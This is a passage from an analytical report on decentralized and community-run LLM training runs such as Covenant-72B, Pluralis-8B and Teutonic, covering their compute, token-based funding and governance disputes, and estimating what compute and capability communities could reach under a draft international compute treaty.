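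Covenant-72B was already dated when it was released. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it in *ImportAI 449* as a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. He considers its training method the unusual part. The training used just under half of the maximum that the MIRI draft would permit.

### Runs that home computers could join

Pluralis splits its models into parts so that contributors can join with much smaller machines. Its first large public run, Node0-7.5B, drew more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, some with connections as slow as 80 Mbps. Machines often dropped out while sharing updates. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that in some rounds nodes combined their results with only 10 per cent of their peers. The run stopped after 36.6 billion tokens. INTELLECT-1, which ran on 112 H100s, used about 36 times as much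 computing in total.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer GPUs, helped train Pluralis-8B over 40 days. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a centralized cluster of H100s with the same computing power would have. The model's loss stayed close to that of a centralized comparison run, which is good evidence that the method works on unreliable machines.

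The run is much weaker evidence that volunteers can supply the computing power. On 19 May, during the run, Pluralis' public dashboard, *Agora*, showed that the company's own machines provided 92 per cent of it. The whole network was about as powerful as 29 H100s, so outside contributors supplied the equivalent of two or three. Their share may have grown later, since many more nodes joined before the end. Avraham and colleagues mention only "a small set of operator nodes", but a few powerful machines can do more work than hundreds of gaming cards.

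Press accounts have exaggerated the scale of these runs. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Pluralis run in June on "thousands" of GPUs, many more than the 330 contributor nodes reported in the company's own paper. "Thousands" would be more accurate for the much shorter Node0 run.

Pluralis trained a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026, but on only 62.4 billion tokens, using about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the run as a test of a new design in which contributors' machines pass data directly to one another. In the earlier run, the data went through central coordinating programs.

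Other groups have also used modest hardware. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate Nvidia L40S server cards. Together, the cards have about as much computing power as six H100s, so the MIRI draft would not require registration even if inspectors counted them as one cluster. CrowdGPT, from December 2026, runs on home computers, but its comparisons are with models that have fewer than 1 billion parameters.

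### Improving a company's model

INTELLECT-2 is far more capable than INTELLECT-1, mainly because Prime Intellect started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Alibaba had built QwQ-32B on a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is seven times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and well above the MIRI ceiling.

The community's own contribution was small. In Prime Intellect's tests, reinforcement learning raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 76.6 to 78.8. The year's two exams have 30 questions in total, so the gain was less than one question. The score on the 2025 exams rose from 64.8 to 64.9. The score on a coding test rose from 66.1 to 67.8, while the score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5.

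Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B heavily with reinforcement learning, so there may have been little left to gain from similar mathematics and coding problems. These results therefore do not establish that decentralized reinforcement learning is ineffective. The run showed that hundreds of scattered machines could generate useful training data without damaging a strong model.

For INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, Prime Intellect used 512 H200 chips in one cluster for about two months. It again started from a Chinese company's model, this time one with 106 billion parameters. The company most likely switched to a single cluster for convenience. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 212 gigabytes, so a machine with a 500 Mbps connection would need almost an hour to download each new version, compared with seconds inside a cluster. The company also didn't have to check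 the work of strangers or wait for slow machines.

Nous Research continued to use its Psyche network for post-training. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes Nous's first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche. The model has 36 billion parameters, and Nous reports that it nearly matches the company's earlier 70-billion-parameter model. ByteDance did the original training, and the nodes used for post-training were in data centres. Both projects suggest that communities can currently offer users a better model by improving a company's open weights than by training their own, as long as companies keep publishing weights.

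### Announcements of larger models

Covenant-72B's claim to be the largest has rivals, but these are based on parameter counts and not on how much training the models received. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, announced in March that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B appeared. It pointed out that its model was 48 per cent larger.

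*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the published research behind this claim, describes a method that splits a model across chips, compresses the updates and sends them while training continues. It reports that the method could train a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, 357 times faster than the ordinary method over the same connection. The paper appeared in June 2025, a month before the date 0G Labs gives for the training. Its example network joins two clusters of 16 chips each, which is closer to a company linking its data centres than to a community pooling its machines.

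A developer can show that its software can train a model of a certain size without producing a finished model. 0G Labs promised to train the model again in public and then release the weights, checkpoints and test results. Until other people can download and test the weights, they can't tell whether the model is better than Covenant-72B.

Orion-100B's size is a misleading guide to how much training it received. Macrocosmos, the company where Cruz works, trained this 100-billion-parameter model for about two days on 48 A100 chips in five American data centres, then stopped because of the cost. By then the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens, using about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total. Cruz acknowledges this and presents the run as a test of the system.

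Macrocosmos's test went well. Training was about 65 per cent as fast as on similar chips in one place, and each machine cost only $1.25 an hour to rent. But Macrocosmos chose all the machines. In June 2025, it had let anyone join a 15-billion-parameter run, and the system collapsed almost immediately because of overload and attacks. It plans to admit outsiders again later.

Bittensor, the blockchain network that had hosted Covenant-72B, made the most ambitious announcement. In April 2026 its co-founder Jacob Steeves, known online as Const, promised a 1-trillion-parameter model. He said contributors would first train a 1-billion-parameter model in a week and a 30-billion-parameter model in a month, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. BlockEden.xyz reported that the trillion-parameter run would take place in mid-to-late May.

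TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* reported that by mid-June the project was working on a model with 24 billion parameters. In August the project released an even smaller model, Teutonic-I. It markets Teutonic-I as a 10-billion-parameter model, but the model has 8.6 billion, less than a hundredth of the promised size.

Its contributors competed instead of pooling their computers as Covenant AI's contributors had. Each took the current best model and trained it further on their own. An evaluator then compared the two versions on the same text, and the challenger won if its loss was lower by a clear margin. Challengers won 203 of the 2,163 contests held between 2 June and 10 August.

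The scores look impressive for such a small model, but nobody has independently reproduced them, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page where the model is available. *Teutonic-I 10B* reports a score of 75.3 on MMLU and an average of 62.3 over 11 tests, compared with 57.6 for Covenant-72B. It doesn't name the training data or say whether anyone checked the data for test questions. Contributors could use any hardware and didn't have to report how much they used, so even accurate scores wouldn't show how much computing power a community can combine.

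The next planned model has 110 billion parameters. In late August, its description in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, shared by the Hugging Face user greyAll, stated that the weights were still random and training had not begun. No finished trillion-parameter model appears to have followed by December.

### How contributors are paid

Someone who spends $1,200 a day on chips usually wants something in return, and Bittensor pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. It has more than 100 subnets, each with a different task. "Miners" do the work, such as training a model, and "validators" score it to determine each miner's pay, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*. A subnet's owner pays a fee to register it and then sets its rules.

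The money comes from newly created tokens, so it depends on what investors will pay for them. In December 2025 the network halved its total payout to 3,600 TAO a day, and it now pays only subnets that attract more investment than they lose, according to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*. At the early April 2026 price of roughly $276 per token, the daily payout was worth about $1 million. Renting machines for Covenant-72B's 24 or so active participants would have cost around $29,000 a day, or about 3 per cent of that payout.

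So token payments can finance a run of this size while investors are enthusiastic, but they are an unreliable way to fund a longer one. If the token's price falls, every contributor's income drops at once, while the cost of renting chips stays the same. A subnet's income also depends on how many people buy its token, and those buyers may care more about the next announcement than about whether anyone uses the model.

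The rules for dividing payouts affect what contributors do. Covenant AI's system rewarded many participants each round for helping to improve a shared model. When Steeves launched Teutonic, the owner of the best model received the subnet's entire payout until someone produced a better one. He argued that the earlier system had forced everyone to use the same hardware and left little room for clever ideas. His version allows any hardware, but it gives people a reason to compete instead of pooling their chips.

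Pluralis offers a different incentive, as Avraham and colleagues want contributors to jointly own the model and share in its value. Each machine holds only part of the model, and the company has developed a way to prevent anyone from extracting the complete weights. If that works, contributors could charge for access, but the model would not be open-weight, and a community that wants to publish its weights would have to give up this income. In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis hosted the service that saved copies of the model, so contributors still had to trust the company.

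### The dispute over Covenant

Covenant-72B's organisers left Bittensor a month after the model came out. On 10 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of controlling the network and called its decentralization "theatre", according to BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells services to blockchain developers. It reports that Dare sold about 37,000 TAO for roughly $10.2 million within hours. The token's price fell 20 to 28 per cent, depending on the period measured, which reduced the pay of miners who were not involved in the dispute.

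TAO Daily, a news site sympathetic to Bittensor, gives Steeves's side. He says he originally wrote Covenant AI's training system, and he considered it too limited for larger models. He also warned people not to buy its token while Dare still held the subnet's ownership key. Ten days after Dare left, Steeves proposed that subnet owners lock up their tokens for months or years to keep their voting rights, a rule Dare had reportedly drafted.

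Dare's complaint about central control has some independent support. CVJ.CH reports that a single organisation, the Opentensor Foundation, controls how the blockchain approves new entries. That doesn't prove that Steeves used this power unfairly, or that he personally had as much control as Dare alleged.

Covenant AI's model was already public before the split, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Miners then restarted all three of the company's subnets from open-source code, without Covenant AI. But the subnet that had trained a 72-billion-parameter model restarted under new rules with a model of 0.9 billion parameters, and four months later had reached 8.6 billion. The Covenant team's departure may not be the only reason for the smaller models, since Steeves had chosen to replace the old system. But the code and willing miners were not enough to produce another model of the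 original size that year.

Other projects depend on their organisers at least as heavily. Pluralis runs the only program that can admit machines to its network, and Prime Intellect selected every contributor to INTELLECT-1. Nous accepted only approved participants for Consilience, although it emphasises that software on a blockchain coordinates Psyche with no human intermediary. Every run in the first table had an identifiable company that recruited the contributors, wrote the software and decided what to train.

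## How much computing a community could gather

Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the most of any community training run so far. Whether later runs could be much larger depends mainly on how many chips people will contribute, because the training methods could probably handle more.

### The growth trend

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing behind the largest decentralized projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training runs had grown about fivefold a year. The decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4.

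If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year. The number of years needed to close it, t, is given by

4^t = 1,000

t = ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5.0

Epoch AI itself estimates that catching up would take five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000 times. The difference is probably due to rounding. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1,700 times as much as Consilience, a gap that would take 5.4 years to close. By any of these figures, decentralized runs would catch up around the end of 2030 or in 2031.

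The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If decentralized runs grew tenfold a year instead of 20-fold, they would take ten years to catch up, and if they grew fivefold a year, they would never catch up.

Growth already seems to have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 had used 16 months earlier, an increase of just under fivefold a year. Nobody appears to have published a larger community run by December 2026. Had computing grown 20-fold a year from INTELLECT-1 onwards, a run that month would have used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 60 times Covenant-72B's total. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and INTELLECT-1 may have been unusually large for its time. But the earlier 600,000-fold growth started from very little computing. If it ended at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for these projects, it must have started at 10¹⁸ FLOP,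 which a single H100 can do in little more than an hour.

Besides using the trend, Epoch AI compares decentralized training with a large volunteer computing project, the Bitcoin network and the world's total stock of AI chips.

### Folding@home

Folding@home is a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. It became famous in early 2020, when it turned to the virus that causes Covid-19. Epoch AI uses its reported peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so 100 days at that speed would give

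2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This agrees with Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁵, which Epoch compares to GPT-4 and other models of that generation. That figure is about 20 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft.

The project's own scientists estimated a lower peak of 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*). They counted only devices that had taken part within a three-day window, whereas the project's website used a longer one. They also assumed that every device was slower than a graphics card from before 2015. At that speed, 100 days of computing would total 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

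Both figures assume the peak would last 100 days. Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months, but most of the new volunteers later left. By March 2023 its speed was about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, roughly an eightieth of the reported peak. A hundred days at that speed would provide about half the computing used to train Covenant-72B.

The pandemic also gave people an exceptional reason to volunteer. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that people liked having something useful to do when they felt helpless. Some people feel strongly about open AI models, but Node0, the community run with the most home hardware, drew only about 1,700 GPUs.

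The work was also easier to divide among volunteers. A Folding@home volunteer's machine downloads a piece of a simulation, works on it for anything from tens of minutes to a few days without waiting for other machines, and contacts the server again only at the end. The 4.8 million processor cores would also be of little use for training a large language model.

Graphics cards are much faster than they were in 2020. If a good recent gaming card can sustain 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second in training, 280,000 of them would deliver about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁵. The efficiency lost by spreading a run over so many nodes would probably cancel out this gain. Epoch AI's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a huge and enthusiastic volunteer movement could do, but no volunteer effort in AI has come close to that size.

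### Bitcoin

Epoch AI's most generous comparison is with Bitcoin mining machines. It uses a mining company's estimate that equipment and buildings cost $30 million for every 10¹⁸ guesses per second. The whole network was running at about 943 times that rate, so its equipment would be worth about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion.

That much money would pay for an AI data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier site, such as Microsoft's near Atlanta, can do about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. Over 100 days this comes to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to Epoch's own figure of 3 × 10²⁷. Epoch's earlier study of a 10-gigawatt network had a similar result, with servers and buildings costing about $24 billion per gigawatt and each gigawatt supplying about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

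The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison is about money, not usable hardware. Bitcoin machines cannot train a model because their chips do only one kind of calculation. A community would have to raise another $30 billion to buy AI chips.

Bitcoin miners invested this much because they expected to profit. The network creates about 450 new bitcoins a day. At roughly $90,000 each, the price when Epoch AI wrote, a year's new bitcoins were worth nearly $15 billion, or half the value of the equipment. This income explains why miners keep buying machines despite large electricity bills. People who train an open-weight model have no comparable income, because anyone can download the model without paying them.

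The closest equivalent is Bittensor's token payout, which at the price in early April 2026 came to about $365 million a year, a fortieth of the value of new bitcoins. Covenant-72B's rental cost of about $1.6 million works out to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, Bittensor's entire payout would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP a year if the network did nothing else, and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $10 billion.

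### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centres had about 300,000 each, less than 2 per cent of the total. If every chip ran at 30 per cent of its peak speed for 100 days, together they would deliver about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At the slower pace of the machines used for Covenant-72B, they would deliver about 3 × 10²⁸. One chip in a thousand would be enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

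Most of these chips are already in use, which would make it difficult for a community to gather them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) raised the estimate of chips sold by the end of 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million, or 38 to 51 per cent of the chips in operation. The rest of the running chips were used to run smaller companies' models, recommend videos and advertisements, and serve cloud customers, among other things.

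Ownership is even more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that share holds for the 15.7 million H100-equivalents, everyone else owned about 4.6 million. Many of those owners rent out their chips and would expect a community to pay the market price, which rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 as supply tightened. Some chips may sit idle between customers, but a network that relied on them would lose machines whenever demand rose.

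The stock also excludes Nvidia's gaming cards, according to Epoch AI's methodology. These are the hardware volunteers are most likely to own, and tens of millions of people have one. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* overcounts usable chips, because it includes chips that customers have received but not yet installed and doesn't subtract those that have worn out.

### Whether decentralized runs could catch up

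Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that today's largest decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. It says that with longer training, they could produce runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than today's, so the current growth rate could last for three to six years.

The last step seems to contain a mistake. At 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8 years. Three to six years would be right for fourfold annual growth, which is how fast the gap closes, not how fast decentralized runs grow.

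The correction strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion. If the largest decentralized run grew 20-fold a year, it would reach the Bitcoin-sized limit of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the autumn of 2028. By then, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 16 times as much. Decentralized training would run out of chips and money before it caught up.

Epoch AI's estimate that Covenant AI's network was working at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second also looks too high. At that speed, the network would have finished training Covenant-72B in about six days, but the published settings imply that it took about 80 days, at around 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Folding@home's peak was 34 times that speed, which agrees with the lower end of Epoch AI's 30- to 3,000-fold range.

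Epoch AI considers it unlikely that decentralized developers will gather frontier amounts of computing this decade. Slower growth since 2024 and the lack of income like Bitcoin's support that view.

### What a treaty would change

Epoch AI's comparisons all come from conditions in which people can lawfully buy chips, join a network and get paid, and it did not model a treaty.

If parties obeyed the MIRI draft treaty, a community could catch up by matching the largest legal model instead of a frontier that grows fivefold a year. That would take only about 500 H100-equivalents running for 100 days, at a cost of about $3.3 million.

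Registration would put most of the world's AI chips out of reach of an unauthorised training run. Almost all of the chips that Epoch AI counted are in data centres far above the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and every participant in Covenant-72B exceeded that limit too. That would leave gaming cards, very small clusters and chips their owners had not declared.

Communities would also lose access to rented chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing. They say only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Cloud companies also record how much computing each customer uses and how much data they move, so they know who is renting large amounts. Governments could have them share this information to catch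 a customer who splits a training run between several providers.

This argument is convincing for frontier models but weaker for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Many small cloud companies could supply 500 H100-equivalents, and an order of that size would not stand out. Inspectors would have to watch far more than a dozen companies, although the registration rule would give them a list of these companies.

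The threat of prosecution would probably discourage volunteers more than it discouraged people who shared music illegally. File sharing continued in the 2000s even though the American record industry took legal action against some 30,000 people, but file sharers got the songs they wanted straight away. Volunteers in a training run have to keep a machine connected for weeks before they get a model. Since people who didn't contribute can download it too, many supporters would sensibly leave the risk to others.

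Governments could also cut off funding. Contributors who earn tokens have to exchange them for ordinary currency to pay for chips and electricity, and most do this through companies that need a licence. In 2022 the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. The software kept running, but far fewer people used it. A ban would do even more damage to a token that people buy in the hope that its price will rise, because the news would drive those buyers away.

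A ban might attract some people who had never cared about open models. Folding@home shows how quickly volunteers can arrive when they believe in a cause. But those volunteers only had to give electricity and spare computing time, and didn't have to be willing to break the law.

### Three scenarios

The amount of computing a community could gather under a treaty depends mostly on how many countries enforce it. The estimates here assume a 100-day training run. Each H100-equivalent in Covenant-72B's network did about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. The totals don't subtract any efficiency lost from using many nodes.

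If nearly every country adopted the limits in the MIRI draft and communities obeyed them, the law would restrict community training more than the supply of chips would. Communities could use up to 10²² FLOP without permission, which takes five H100-equivalents, and up to 10²⁴ FLOP with the inspectors' approval, which takes about 500. Communities have already gathered almost that many.

Training runs near the higher limit would probably stop being decentralized. Inspectors could hardly supervise twenty owners on several continents, so they would probably insist that the organisers use one declared facility. The organisers might also prefer this, because if the treaty stopped frontier training, many data centres would have spare chips, which could become much cheaper to rent.

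Under a looser cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, money would become the limit. The daily cost of Covenant-72B's machines was roughly 3 per cent of Bittensor's daily payouts. A community that received that share for a year could afford about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3 × 10²⁵ with 30 per cent.

**Tolerated in non-party states.** In this scenario, the United States, China and the main chip-making countries join, but a few countries with existing data centres stay out and let communities work openly. Those countries cannot import new AI chips, and contributors in party states mostly stay away. At the low end, a community gathers 500 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Covenant-72B's network had at a typical moment. At the high end, it gathers 10,000, about as many as one national supercomputer has. Renting that many for 100 days would cost about $67 million at 2026 prices, so the community would need a rich backer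 or a profitable token. The resulting range is 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

These amounts would fall as the chips wore out, typically after three to six years, according to Epoch AI.

In the **prohibited nearly everywhere** scenario, almost every country enforces the rules, payments are difficult, and organisers admit only people they trust. The low estimate is the amount of computing that home computers have contributed to legal runs. Node0 used 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. Outside contributors to Pluralis-8B supplied about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, if their 8 per cent share on 19 May was typical of the whole run.

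The high estimate assumes 2,000 good gaming cards that run half the time, plus ten people who each have 16 H100s. The cards would supply about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP and the H100s about 3.2 × 10²³, for a total of roughly 6 × 10²³. This would require more cards than Node0 attracted when taking part was legal, and ten people who would each risk $500,000 of equipment. A single informer could also end the run early.

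| Scenario | H100-equivalents working for 100 days | Training compute (FLOP) | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal below the cap in the MIRI draft | 5 to 500 | 10²² to 10²⁴ | The law |
| Tolerated in non-party states | 500 to 10,000 | 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ | Chips and money |
| Prohibited nearly everywhere | 1 to 300 | 2 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²³ | Trust and fear of prosecution |

The ranges are wide because nobody has tried to train a large model under a ban. The number of willing contributors is the most uncertain assumption, and the total computing is proportional to it. A longer training run would add to the total only if the contributors kept participating.

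Epoch AI observes that decentralized training limits which models a government can control by monitoring large data centres. On these assumptions, communities could still train models up to about the size of Covenant-72B under a widely enforced ban. If one or two countries tolerated the training, that limit could rise more than thirtyfold.

### If a government pooled its public computers

A sympathetic government could offer far more computing than volunteers can. Europe is a useful test case because it has many separate public supercomputers and several governments that want their own AI systems. Training a model across those supercomputers would be distributed rather than decentralized training.

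*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, compared with about 1.4 million in the United States. Including confirmed and likely projects, it projects that Europe will have about 3.2 million by 2030, compared with at least 19.4 million in the United States.

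They find that distributed training would ease two of Europe's problems, because electricity companies are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one enormous one, and governments agree more easily when more countries host part of the project. Distributed training can also combine clusters that are individually too small for frontier work, though it cannot increase the total number of chips.

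A pool of 123,000 H100-equivalents would deliver about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at the pace of Covenant-72B's machines, or about 6 × 10²⁶ at 30 per cent of peak 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI assumes for professional data centres. Grok 4's training compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls within this range. But Europe would have to devote all of its AI chips to the training run, including those owned by private companies.

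The true number of chips may be several times higher. RAND's figures for Europe and the United States add up to about 1.5 million, whereas Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running worldwide. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, puts the European Union's share of global AI supercomputing capacity at about 5 per cent. If the same share applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the EU would have between 600,000 and 800,000 chips. These sources count different things, so neither total is reliable.

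A government can commit its own machines much more easily than private ones. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, and Switzerland's Alps has more than 10,000. Adding the large public machines in Italy, Spain, Finland and Britain probably brings the total to around 50,000 H100-equivalents. At Covenant-72B's pace, these machines could deliver about 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If scientists kept nine-tenths of the computing time for other research, about 10²⁵ FLOP would be left, ten times the MIRI ceiling.

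Public bodies have begun to support such projects on a smaller scale. In August 2025, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs supercomputers for the EU and other European countries, granted 600,000 node-hours on Italy's Leonardo machine for a language model with 27 billion parameters. A node-hour is one hour's use of one of the machine's servers, each with four AI chips. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* describes the plan. EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept* describes a larger grant that November of 800,000 node-hours on Finland's LUMI to train a 32-billion-parameter model across different European supercomputers.

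If the chips ran at 30 per cent of their peak speed, the grants would provide about 8 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The LUMI grant alone would exceed the MIRI ceiling. Both documents describe the developers' plans, so they are evidence of what public bodies will fund, but not of whether the training worked.

Even projects with official support struggle to get enough computing. OpenEuroLLM (2026), a publicly funded group building open models for European languages, reported in March that securing more computing for its final models was still a significant challenge. A tenth of Europe's public capacity is therefore a more realistic guess than all of it for what a community could gather.

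The EU also plans five "AI gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, according to interface, a think tank. Together they could deliver at least 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. A €20 billion fund would cover only about a third of the construction costs. The chips would have to arrive before a treaty cut off exports to countries that had refused to join.

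## What capability that computing would buy

If a few countries outside a treaty tolerated community training, a community might gather up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. A model trained with that much computing in December 2026 should be better than GPT-4, because developers have since learned to do more with each FLOP. It should be worse than a model a company trained with the same amount, because spreading a run over many nodes wastes some of the computing.

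### Effective compute

Researchers put these gains and losses on one scale by converting them into effective compute. This is the amount of computing a developer would have needed to make an equally capable model with the methods of some earlier date. For a decentralized run,

effective compute = C × g^t ÷ p

where C is the training compute, t is the number of years since a reference model, and p is the loss from decentralization. Algorithmic progress, g, is the factor by which the computing needed for a given capability falls each year. If g is 3, a model that took nine units of computing two years ago takes one unit today.

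With GPT-4 as the reference, t is 3.75 years. Epoch AI's rough estimate for 10,000 nodes gives p = 6, and a much-cited 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues gives g = 3. The result is

2 × 10²⁵ × 3^3.75 ÷ 6 ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

or about ten times GPT-4. The sixfold loss cancels only about 20 months of progress at this rate, so g matters much more than p.

### How fast training methods improve

Published estimates of g vary widely. The 2024 study covered models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6 by its main method, and its direct comparisons of individual models range from 2 to 400. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. Its results had a median of 16 and a weighted average of 60. It forecast about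 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

Ho reviewed this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, though he suggests the guess might change from day to day.

One common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less computing than any before them, and measure how fast the amount needed fell. Few models qualify at each level, so a single outlier can badly distort the estimate. xAI used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Less than five months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within one point of Grok 4's score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities with under a hundredth of the computing. An estimate based on those two models alone would show progress of more than 100,000-fold a year,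 an implausible rate.

Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once, but their assumptions can bias the result. One of Ho's papers assumed that all developers were equally skilled at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Benchmark scores can also overstate progress, since developers can train specifically for the benchmarks. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found it reasonable that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, but considered that rate too high as a measure of algorithmic progress.

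The multiples of GPT-4 in these estimates are easier to interpret as scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 a score of 126. In September 2026 the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The frontier therefore rose about 11.4 points a year.

If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year over the same period, effective compute grew by a factor of 5 × g. A model with m times GPT-4's effective compute should then score about

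126 + 11.4 × ln m ÷ ln(5g)

For 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with p = 6, this gives:

| Yearly progress (g) | Effective compute, as a multiple of GPT-4's | Rough ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 130 |
| 3 | 10 | 136 |
| 6 | 140 | 142 |
| 10 | 940 | 146 |
| 20 | 13,000 | 149 |
| 60 | 780,000 | 153 |

The scores vary much less than the multiples because a higher g gives the community more effective compute but also means that each point on the index has taken more effective compute to gain. With g = 3, the model would be close to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 of April 2025, which scored 138. With g = 20, it would be close to GPT-5 of August 2025, which scored 150. Under the most generous estimate, it would still be 13 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

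### What real models achieved

These figures assume that a community would benefit from new methods as much as the companies that develop them. Covenant-72B suggests otherwise. It scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released 32 months earlier and trained with 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's rule for p gives about 1.7 for the 17 or so participants in a typical round. With g = 3, Covenant-72B's effective compute should have been

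4.8 × 10²³ × 3^2.67 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is six times as much as Llama 2 had, yet Covenant-72B scored lower than Llama 2 on five of seven tests. If the two models are treated as equally capable, g was only about 1.5 for Covenant AI. At that rate, a community with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would reach about three-quarters of GPT-4's effective compute.

The same calculation for models with a published ECI score shows which developers did better or worse than g = 3 would suggest:

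| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Release | ECI by the formula | Actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | Nov 2024 | 107 | About 98 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | July 2025 | 150 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Dec 2025 | 132 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Jan 2026 | 134 | 148 |

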